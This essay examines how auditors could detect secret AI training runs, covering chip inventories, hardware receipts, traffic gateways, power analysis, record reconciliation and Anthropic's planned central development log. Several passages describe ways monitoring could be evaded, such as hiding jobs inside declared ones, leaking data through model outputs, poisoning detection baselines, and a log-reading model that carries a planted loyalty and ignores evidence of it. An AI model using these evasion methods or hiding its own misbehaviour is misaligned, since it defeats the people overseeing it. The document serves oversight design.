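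Shavit's own estimates are for much larger jobs. For an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, inspectors would need to make about 60 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. They would need 24,300 checks a year to have the same chance of catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Shavit also estimates that about 230 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs, could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations.

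This arithmetic depends on a complete inventory. If the eight chips are missing from the list, inspectors can check all 100,000 chips on it and find nothing. GAO had the same difficulty at the labor board, where it could search only for logins by accounts the agency had told it about.

A developer's own inventory is a weak basis for sampling, because whoever leaves a machine out of the central log may be able to leave it out of the inventory too. Shavit's proposed directory would track each chip from the factory through every change of owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. Without such a directory, an auditor could compare the developer's list with invoices from the companies that sold it chips and servers, but would also have to account for chips the developer had resold or scrapped. Shavit suggests an investigation if an owner loses a large number of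 chips, but a loss of eight would not seem unusual.

### Guarantee processors and network taps

Later proposals would record more than occasional snapshots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), compares security features inside AI chips with separate devices attached to the chips. The researchers find that secure chips could give the most exact account of a job, and note that one such feature, a signed certificate linking a model to its code and data, already exists in limited form. But they doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined owner, and they favor separate devices for hardware already in use.

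One family of such devices is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a guarantee processor accompanies each AI chip and counts the operations behind every result. When the chip passes a result to another chip, the processor sends a receipt with it. An auditor can add up the receipts to trace a finished model back to its random starting weights. The receipts can also contain hashes of the training data.

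Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 10^25 operations, and the receipts show another 10^20 operations at the end. The auditor would know that someone had trained the model again after the declared run, and could ask for the data behind the hashes. Being short would not keep a job out of the receipts, as it could with random snapshots.

A developer might try to break the chain by bringing the results of a hidden job into the cluster as if they were ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes recording a hash of everything that enters from outside. It estimates that a log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes. The log would not prove that the outside data was legitimate, but it would give an auditor something specific to ask about. The larger difficulty is that a chip without a guarantee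 processor produces no receipts, so the inventory has to be complete here as well.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. An outside verifier would receive only the hashes. It could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check whether the developer's declared work produced that data. If the developer had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

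The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the verifier and the verifier check whether the developer has altered the hashes. Each side supplies half of the randomness for any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can use them to send out a hidden message.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of a secret job from leaving, and say that the gateway does not directly prevent the job from running. They estimate that a developer could still hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (roughly a word fragment) of its models' ordinary answers. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, although better methods of reproducing the answers could reduce the leak.

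A model with a secret loyalty can do harm from inside the data center by serving customers, and its answers to them would pass through the gateway. If the developer claimed to be running the original model, a verifier who reran some requests on that model should get different answers, at least when the requests triggered the hidden behavior. But a model that managed the company's own cluster might never send an answer through the gateway.

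Taps between machines inside the data center would catch more. But many AI servers hold eight chips, and a job that fits in one server may produce little outside traffic beyond loading the weights and data. Baker and colleagues point out that tapping every link between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them.

### What electricity use reveals

Every computation uses electricity, and a power meter does not depend on software that an administrator can change. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy is a poor measure of how much computing was done. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy used by one operation varied about 25-fold across number formats. Even within one common format, it varied twofold, mostly with the values being multiplied. A developer could run its declared work using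 little energy, let the inspector assume that the work needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

In the worst case, their calculation could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. With the strictest additional checks, which include rerunning the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. In a data center with 100,000 chips, that would still allow secret computing equal to the capacity of about 5,900 chips.

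The pattern of electricity use is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from one meter covering a whole data center. Their program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise they tried hid 13% of runs for a full day, but in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computing.

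This would help enforce a ban on large training runs but is a poor test for secret fine-tuning. The simulated data center ran four small fine-tuning jobs at all times, each using a little over 1% of the peak power for AI work, and the program had to treat them as background. An AI developer's research cluster trains models legitimately all day, so an auditor would learn little from an alarm for training.

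Sensors on individual chips can detect smaller jobs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by an H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used the same kind of chip but recorded its current only during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests to a small model, typically within three seconds.

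It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held across 100,000 chips, an inspector would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the system would need stricter rules before anyone could use it at that scale.

Kimpson also found a weakness that an insider could exploit. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold stopped the system from detecting one kind of hidden training, and no extra alarms warned the inspector. Someone outside the developer would therefore have to control what the chips run while the inspector makes those recordings. The method also suits machines that are supposed to be idle or answering customers better than machines that are allowed to train.

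### Reconciling the records

An auditor can learn more by comparing several imperfect records than by relying on any one, a practice accountants call reconciliation. Baker and colleagues apply the idea to AI as "compute accounting", in which an inspector estimates how much the chips were used and checks whether the declared jobs explain nearly all of that use.

| Record | Who holds it | How precise it is |
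|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The developer's cluster administrators | Machine and time for each job, if someone recorded it |
| Chip inventory | The developer's purchasing staff, and the companies that sold the chips | Number of chips sold, but little about their use |
| Electricity | The utility for the whole site, and the building's operator for any meters on individual servers | Good for telling a busy server from an idle one, poor for counting operations |
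| Network traffic | The developer's network team, and internet carriers for traffic that leaves the site | Volume on each monitored cable, but nothing about work inside one server |
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider and the developer's finance staff | Chip-hours rented, but not what the chips did |

Comparing only the totals would miss a small job, because ordinary record-keeping errors would probably be larger than the job itself.

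Comparing the records machine by machine is much more sensitive than comparing totals. If the scheduler lists a server as idle all weekend while its meter shows eight chips near full power, the auditor can ask about that server and that weekend, even though the job was a tiny share of the total.

An administrator might try to explain the missing work by listing the server as broken. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 48 failures a day in a cluster of 100,000 chips. One false entry would not stand out by itself, but a server listed as broken should attract attention if it draws full power for two days.

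Declared and actual counts of operations are harder to reconcile, because they can differ for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. They also use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their capacity, according to Baker and colleagues.

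A careful executive would hide a secret job inside a recorded one. If the recorded job needed 30 hours but the scheduler showed 40, the machines would have had ten hours for the secret job, and the power, billing and job records would still match. An auditor could look for this by estimating how long the recorded job should have taken and asking about the extra time. But honest teams also write slow code, so many of the explanations would be innocent.

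Reconciliation restrains a developer's leaders only if some of the records are beyond their control. If their own staff hold all five, the leaders could order consistent changes to each one, though this would require more people to cooperate than switching off a log. An outside utility or chip seller would have no obligation to follow such an order.

### Renting a cluster and owning one

A developer that rents its machines already has an outside record-keeper, the cloud provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes earlier proposals to require cloud providers to identify customers who develop advanced AI, keep records of their computing, and help verify and enforce rules. The provider knows which machines a customer rented and when, and it may also measure the machines' power use and network traffic.

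A rising cloud bill was one of the warning signs at the labor board, but a developer that reserves a whole cluster for a year may pay the same amount whether it leaves 64 chips idle or uses them for a secret job. To detect such a job, an auditor would need the provider's measurements of individual machines.

A cloud provider has a good reason to record rented chip-hours accurately, because it loses money if it counts too few. It has much less reason to report a large customer's suspicious pattern of use, and it may have closer ties to that customer. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic while renting computing power to it.

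A contract could remove some of that discretion. Before any dispute, the developer could agree that the provider will keep machine-level records for three years and release them to a named auditor on request. The provider could also send the auditor a daily fingerprint of those records, so that the auditor could detect it if the two companies later agreed to change them.

Customers reasonably expect a cloud provider not to inspect their work, and some encrypt it so that the provider can't. But for a first comparison, the auditor would need only a list of machine numbers, start and end times and average power, not the model, its data or its code. Even that list could reveal the size and timing of an unannounced training run, so the auditor would have to keep it confidential.

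A developer that owns its data centers has no such outside record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of such a developer claiming that 80% of its computing serves customers when the whole site is training one model. The electricity company could confirm that the site was busy but would have trouble proving what the chips were doing.

Google is both a cloud provider and an AI developer, and it designs many of the chips on which it trains its models. For those models, the same chief executive oversees the provider's records and the developer's log. Under Shavit's protocol, Google might even sign the firmware meant to restrain it. The companies that manufacture its chips would still know how many they had delivered, which would give an auditor one independent number to start from. For everything else, the auditor would need to install meters or taps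 that Google did not control.

### Readiness, cost, secrecy and tampering

Much of this technology is not ready. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their gateway in hardware, the study of data-center power used simulated data, and Kimpson's result comes from one chip and a small model. Baker and colleagues warn that developers will probably be able to get around both chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas training a secret loyalty into a model might take far less computing power.

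Auditors could begin reconciliation before that research is finished, using invoices, existing server meters and the provider's records to look for machines missing from the log. This would not defeat a government with its own hardware laboratory. An executive who has to rely on a few engineers and keep the secret from everyone else is a less capable opponent, though the small size of the job partly offsets this.

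Cost is a serious objection to proposals that require new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training much more readily than a 20% increase. Adding devices to existing machines should be far cheaper. One sensor per server rack would be enough to start with, though it would be less precise than one per chip. Storing the readings would cost almost nothing, because one four-byte reading per second from each of 12,500 eight-chip servers comes to about 4.3 gigabytes a day.

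Developers also have reason to fear that monitoring devices will leak their secrets. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from a chip's magnetic field, so a detailed sensor could help a spy. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs, random inspections in which the developer takes devices apart, and rules that keep the readings on site, where inspectors would examine them under supervision. For reconciliation, the developer could also insist on meters that take only one reading a second. That is enough to show that a supposedly idle server was working, and should reveal much less about the model than the 200,000 readings a second that Kimpson's sensor took.

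Physical tampering is the hardest problem, because the developer has the chips in its own building. Intel counted a total of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own hardware security technologies and those of a competitor. A developer could also run a hidden cable around a meter, use an unmetered generator, or install batteries to smooth out the regular swings in power use that training causes. Shavit argues that most attacks on a chip leave physical damage that an inspector can find later. Baker and colleagues propose adding cameras, seals that show when someone has opened a device, and checks that the heat leaving the building matches the power entering it.

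These measures would make tampering harder to hide, though still possible. An administrator can stop a logging agent from a desk in a few seconds, but getting around a sealed meter requires somebody to enter the building and work on the wiring, probably on camera and perhaps with the help of an electrician who has no reason to keep it secret.

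## Anthropic's plan to record all critical development work

Most of the meters and chips that would let outsiders check a developer's records are not ready, but Anthropic plans to build a fuller record itself. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, Anthropic says it will gather logs of "all critical AI-development activities" in one place and have AI analyze them, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The AI would look for security threats, concerning behavior by insiders (people and AI systems), and training that departs from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how the model should behave.

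This plan goes further than the company's earlier ones. In October 2024, Anthropic intended to centralize its "major security-centric log sources" and to monitor access to the weights. Those logs could record when an engineer opened the weights, but perhaps not what the engineer then trained the model to do. The new record would also cover training processes and data, which an investigator looking for a secret loyalty would need.

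### The deadline and the clause about the chief executive

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that accompanies the policy, sets a target date of January 1, 2027. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic still listed the goal as open and reported no progress on it, although it gave updates on several others. The company does not appear to have announced since then that it has met the goal.

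Missing the date would not break the policy, because Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic has had mixed results with these goals. *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and retired goals, shows that it finished one on automated attack-testing almost three months early, moved part of a security project from May to September, and retired one on keeping training in line with the constitution. The roadmap's goal is also only "moving toward" a state in which all critical development work is recorded, so Anthropic could reasonably count recording some of that work as progress.

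Anthropic ties the plan to the point when AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, in which case the record of development work may arrive later than it should.

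For the same point, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use AI to cause a catastrophe much more easily. This would probably require an internal usage policy, along with compartmentalization, controls or monitoring to stop staff from getting around it. The recommendation covers contractors as well as employees, including the technical staff with the most access, such as privileged administrators, and everyone else "up to and including the company's CEO".

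But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following it. It makes two conditional promises instead. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety case along the recommended lines. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor with such a model cannot make that case.

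A developer could also satisfy the recommendation as worded by only monitoring its chief executive, without being able to stop them. The policy does not specify who would receive any alert.

| Part of the plan | What Anthropic has promised | What it reported building by October 2026 | What the policy and the roadmap's summary leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central record | A goal of covering all critical development work by January 1, 2027 | Nothing specific to this goal | Which work is critical, who runs the store, how long records last |
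| AI analysis of the record | A search for concerning conduct by people and models | Nothing specific to this goal | Which model reads the record, who instructs it, who gets its alerts |
| Inference verification | A prototype by September 30, 2026 | The prototype, and signatures on all internal token traffic | How much traffic the prototype checks, who approves the reference weights |
| Limits on the chief executive | Only the conditional promises above | Nothing | Who would enforce them |

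### Checking which weights produced an answer

Anthropic started work on inference verification because a sophisticated attacker might break in and modify a model after training. The company wanted a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights. In October it reported a prototype that does this check on the production systems that answer real requests. It did not explain how the prototype works.

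It did publish one possible method. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which uses a kind of cryptographic proof called a zkSNARK. Such a proof is short and can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data that went into it. In outline, the check has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them.
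2. A user sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model.
3. The computers also produce a proof that the committed weights give this answer to this request.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment.

The proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At 80 times, proving one answer in every 1,000 would add about 8% to the cost of running the model. Random checks at that rate would soon expose a complete replacement of the model. But if an altered model answered only one request in 10,000, the checks would reach one of its answers about once in ten million requests.

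The signatures on token traffic are a simpler measure. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key that lets a recipient check that nobody has changed a message since it was signed. The signatures would reveal if someone altered Claude's words on their way between two machines. Anthropic says they have already caught one very rare and harmless fault. By themselves, they would not identify the weights, because a server running an altered model could also sign its answers.

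Suppose an executive has a few engineers fine-tune a secret loyalty into Claude. If they replaced the approved weights on the production servers with the altered ones, the answers should fail verification. But if they presented the altered model as a routine update and somebody approved its weights as the new reference, every answer would pass. Every answer would also pass if they added the loyalty during the model's original training, before there was a commitment to compare it with. And if they ran the altered model on an unmonitored host, nobody would ask it for proofs.

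Secretly fine-tuning a model on prepared examples might leave no trace in the token traffic, because the model does not need to generate any text. Reinforcement learning does require the model to write answers, which the training program then scores. A secret reinforcement learning job might produce unexplained signed traffic if it used Anthropic's ordinary servers, but the engineers could avoid this by generating the answers on the job's own machines.

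Inference verification therefore protects mainly against intruders and administrators who cannot change the reference weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* argues that developers have their own reason to adopt it, since it protects their models from insider tampering. But a chief executive who wants protection against other insiders may still be able to decide which model counts as genuine.

Two other projects that Anthropic considered in February 2026 were more relevant to a secret fine-tune. One was a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through controlled interfaces instead of the raw weights. An engineer would then have to request every training job from a service that could record the request. The other was a study of using confidential computing, which includes hardware attestation, throughout a model's development. By April the company had instead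 chosen inference verification and a mock-up of a highly secure research environment. Either of the first two projects could still become part of the central record.

### Who runs the record and who reads it

In its public summary of the goal, Anthropic does not name the team that will administer the central store. The security department is the obvious candidate, but its head answers to executives. In 2024 the company planned an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by its leadership, to oversee the security programs. A council like that can get other departments to cooperate, which a company-wide record will need, but it is poorly placed to investigate the executives who sponsor it.

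Whoever defines "critical" work will decide how complete the record is. The main training run for the next Claude clearly qualifies. A two-day fine-tuning job on 64 chips might not, especially if a manager describes it as a small experiment. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier log showed that the company can overlook an entire platform by accident. It would be safer to record work on every machine that can load the weights, unless somebody approves an exception, and to record each exception too.

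The policy gives outsiders a limited way to hold Anthropic to the scope of its records. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep to the description or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report, three to six months later. If a report said that every research cluster sends its job records to the central store, leaders could not quietly exempt a cluster without breaking the policy. They could exempt one more easily if the report said only that Anthropic keeps comprehensive records. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report's wording.

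Having AI read the record makes sense because there is too much of it for people to read. If Anthropic's systems produced a million job and access records a day and the AI flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 100 alerts a day, far more than the roughly 50 cases a week that Anthropic's researchers were reading by hand earlier in 2026. The AI could also compare each job's description with its data. If an engineer labeled a job as routine safety training but the examples taught the model to favor one executive, a good AI reader should notice the mismatch.

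However, Anthropic also trains and instructs the AI that reads the record. An executive might be able to hide a project by adding a line to the AI's instructions, without retraining it. The line could look innocent, such as an exemption for a confidential partnership. The record would have to include changes to these instructions, and someone other than that AI would have to review them.

If a version of Claude reads the records, it might share the loyalty it is supposed to find. A model that someone had secretly trained to protect an executive could ignore the records of that training, and later ignore records of the same training in its successors. Anthropic warns more generally in its recommendations that AI systems at this level may have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. METR's *Updates* index lists an October 2026 post arguing that developers should treat the tools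 that record AI behavior as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehavior.

Anthropic has already tried a related check, in which it reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution that Claude could detect. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing.

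That is a sensible way to treat a check for ordinary mistakes, but less so for deliberate tampering, which should be rare enough that a good check finds nothing for years. This review would probably have missed a secret fine-tune anyway, because the engineers behind it would have been unlikely to submit their hidden data for sampling.

Anthropic could rely less on a single model to read the records by also giving them to a second model, preferably from another developer. An older version of Claude would be a weaker alternative, but outsiders could at least hold a fingerprint of it and confirm that nobody had retrained it. Outsiders could also plant test cases, such as a fake job with data that promotes loyalty to a named executive, and check whether the right people are alerted.

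### The Trust, the staff and the embedded evaluators

Three groups outside Anthropic's management can check parts of the plan: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ordinary employees and visiting evaluators. None appears to hold copies or fingerprints of the logs.

The Trust gained several powers on April 29, 2026. It can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and it receives regular briefings. The reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions. They may publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information. The Trust could therefore ask an outside expert to assess Anthropic's description of its central record. But the policy doesn't give the Trust the right to search that record, so the Trust would depend on what executives and reviewers told it.

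Employees may be the more useful check. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with its full-time staff, its board and the Trust. An infrastructure engineer who reads that all research clusters will feed the central record, but knows that one does not, can report the difference anonymously. The board receives quarterly updates on such reports, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy does not require the same for reports about the chief executive.

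This check also depends on how much staff can see. Version 3.4 narrowed the audience for fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share that widely in a company growing so quickly. Other staff with regular clearance still receive a lightly redacted version, which may omit the parts about logging.

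The embedded evaluators have the closest view of any outsiders. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

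METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shows the practical difference between a veto and a right to redact. METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it was and was not able to discuss, but readers often cannot check the reasons for its conclusions.

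The same arrangement could work better for logs. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a finding such as "14 machines able to load the weights sent no records in October", so Anthropic would have little excuse to redact it. However, METR's November work was about how much AI is speeding up research, not about administrators or executives.

Employee-like access may not include the most important records. Most employees at a well-run developer cannot see who has read the weights, and should not be able to. An evaluator with ordinary permissions could talk to staff and look at dashboards, but would need special permission to search the access log. Since the evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment, the company could presumably also withdraw their access, leaving them with only their notes.

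Anthropic has a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to accuse that developer's chief executive. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on funding, access and independence by December 15, 2026.

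Giving METR or Accenture a full copy of the logs would create a new target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Anthropic could avoid most of this risk by sending its evaluators a daily fingerprint of the record and letting them search the contents on Anthropic's premises.

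### How other developers and standards treat insiders

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the most severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic seems unusual in naming the chief executive as someone a developer's controls should restrain.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable clause or a plan for a single record of all development work. It has let outsiders test some of its monitoring. METR's index describes a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, attacked OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behavior by its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Like Anthropic's existing monitors, that system is meant to watch models more than the people who run them.

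The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs dangerous capabilities with recommended levels of security, mainly to prevent the theft of weights. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models for the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study was about misaligned AI agents, so this access does not show that any of the companies would open its administrators' logs.

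RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders and organized cybercriminals. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate research. SL4 is meant to stop the more routine operations of leading state hackers. But the levels measure protection against model theft, so a developer could in principle reach SL5 and still have a chief executive who orders a secret fine-tune that stays inside the company.

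The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific about ordinary insiders. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Among other measures, it calls for background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights, training in how to recognize and report insider threats, and an internal register of the devices and locations where the weights are stored. The register could help an investigator, who could compare it with the list of machines that send logs. Background checks offer little protection against an executive who hired the person running them. The code's main advantage over Anthropic's policy is that the European Commission, which executives cannot direct, can demand information from developers and fine them under the Act.

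Apollo Research has proposed a form of outside audit that would suit a central log well, although it designed the proposal for scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model cannot reveal some things, such as the coverage of a company's monitors.

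Anthropic could claim that every machine able to load Claude's weights sends its job logs to the central record. An evaluator could then pick machines from purchase invoices, run a harmless test job on each, and look for the entries in the record, since a single missing entry would disprove the claim.

### Why critics want more than trust

Developers rarely make claims as precise as that one. Ajeya Cotra argues that the public cannot build safety standards on judgments it cannot inspect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

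Her objection is stronger for predictions about AI than for logs. Nobody knows how to measure a model's future loyalty reliably, but an inspector could check whether a particular server sent its records last week. Anthropic could allow such inspections without waiting for a better science of AI risk. For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to choose a wide scope for the record, keep it complete and tell them if either changes.

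Anthropic keeps its policy flexible mainly because of competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has also found that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid. For example, its first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished one set three days late because its teams were improving the tests. In response, it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic also withholds some details that would help attackers or competitors.

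The argument from competition is convincing for a long pause in training, which could make a developer lose its lead, but much less so for keeping a log. Recording who started a job, on which machines and with which weights would hardly slow the work, and sending a daily fingerprint of the log to an outsider would take almost no effort. Stricter controls on senior researchers could delay experiments. Anthropic could commit to the log and the daily fingerprint regardless of what its rivals do, and adopt the stricter controls only if they do too.

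Anthropic's explanation for excluding sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard has a similar gap. In 2025 it reasoned that the danger from chemical and biological weapons would come from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It therefore judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. For automated research, it was more worried about sabotage by AI systems. This reasoning may be right about theft, but it does not address a leader who already controls the model and wants to change it.

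### The dangers of one central record

A record detailed enough to expose an executive's misconduct would also contain a great deal about other employees. It could show when they worked, which experiments failed, whose files they opened and what they asked Claude. In Europe, data protection law requires employers to have a legitimate reason for such monitoring and to keep it proportionate. Staff who expect an AI to look for "concerning behavior" may also avoid harmless but unusual work, such as testing how a model could be misused.

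Whistleblowers are most at risk. An engineer who suspects that someone has left a cluster out of the log would probably check its settings, look up old jobs and save a few examples. An AI reviewing the log could mistake this for an insider preparing to steal secrets and raise an alert. If the alert went to the executives responsible for the gap, they would learn who had noticed it before the engineer reported anything. A central record would then give the leadership more control over staff without restraining the leadership itself.

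The store would also be valuable to spies. A complete history of Anthropic's training jobs would reveal which methods worked and which were a waste of money, and would show a thief where the weights are. Collecting that history in one place conflicts with Anthropic's recent decision to share its most sensitive information with fewer people.

The company could limit these dangers by keeping the contents of experiments in separate, restricted stores and putting only job details and fingerprints in the central store. It could also replace employees' names with codes and have the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the list matching codes to names. An AI reading the central records could still notice that one account had started an unexplained job on Saturday night, but an executive would have to ask the Trust whose account it was and give a reason for asking. This works only if the executive's administrators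 cannot reconstruct the list from login records.
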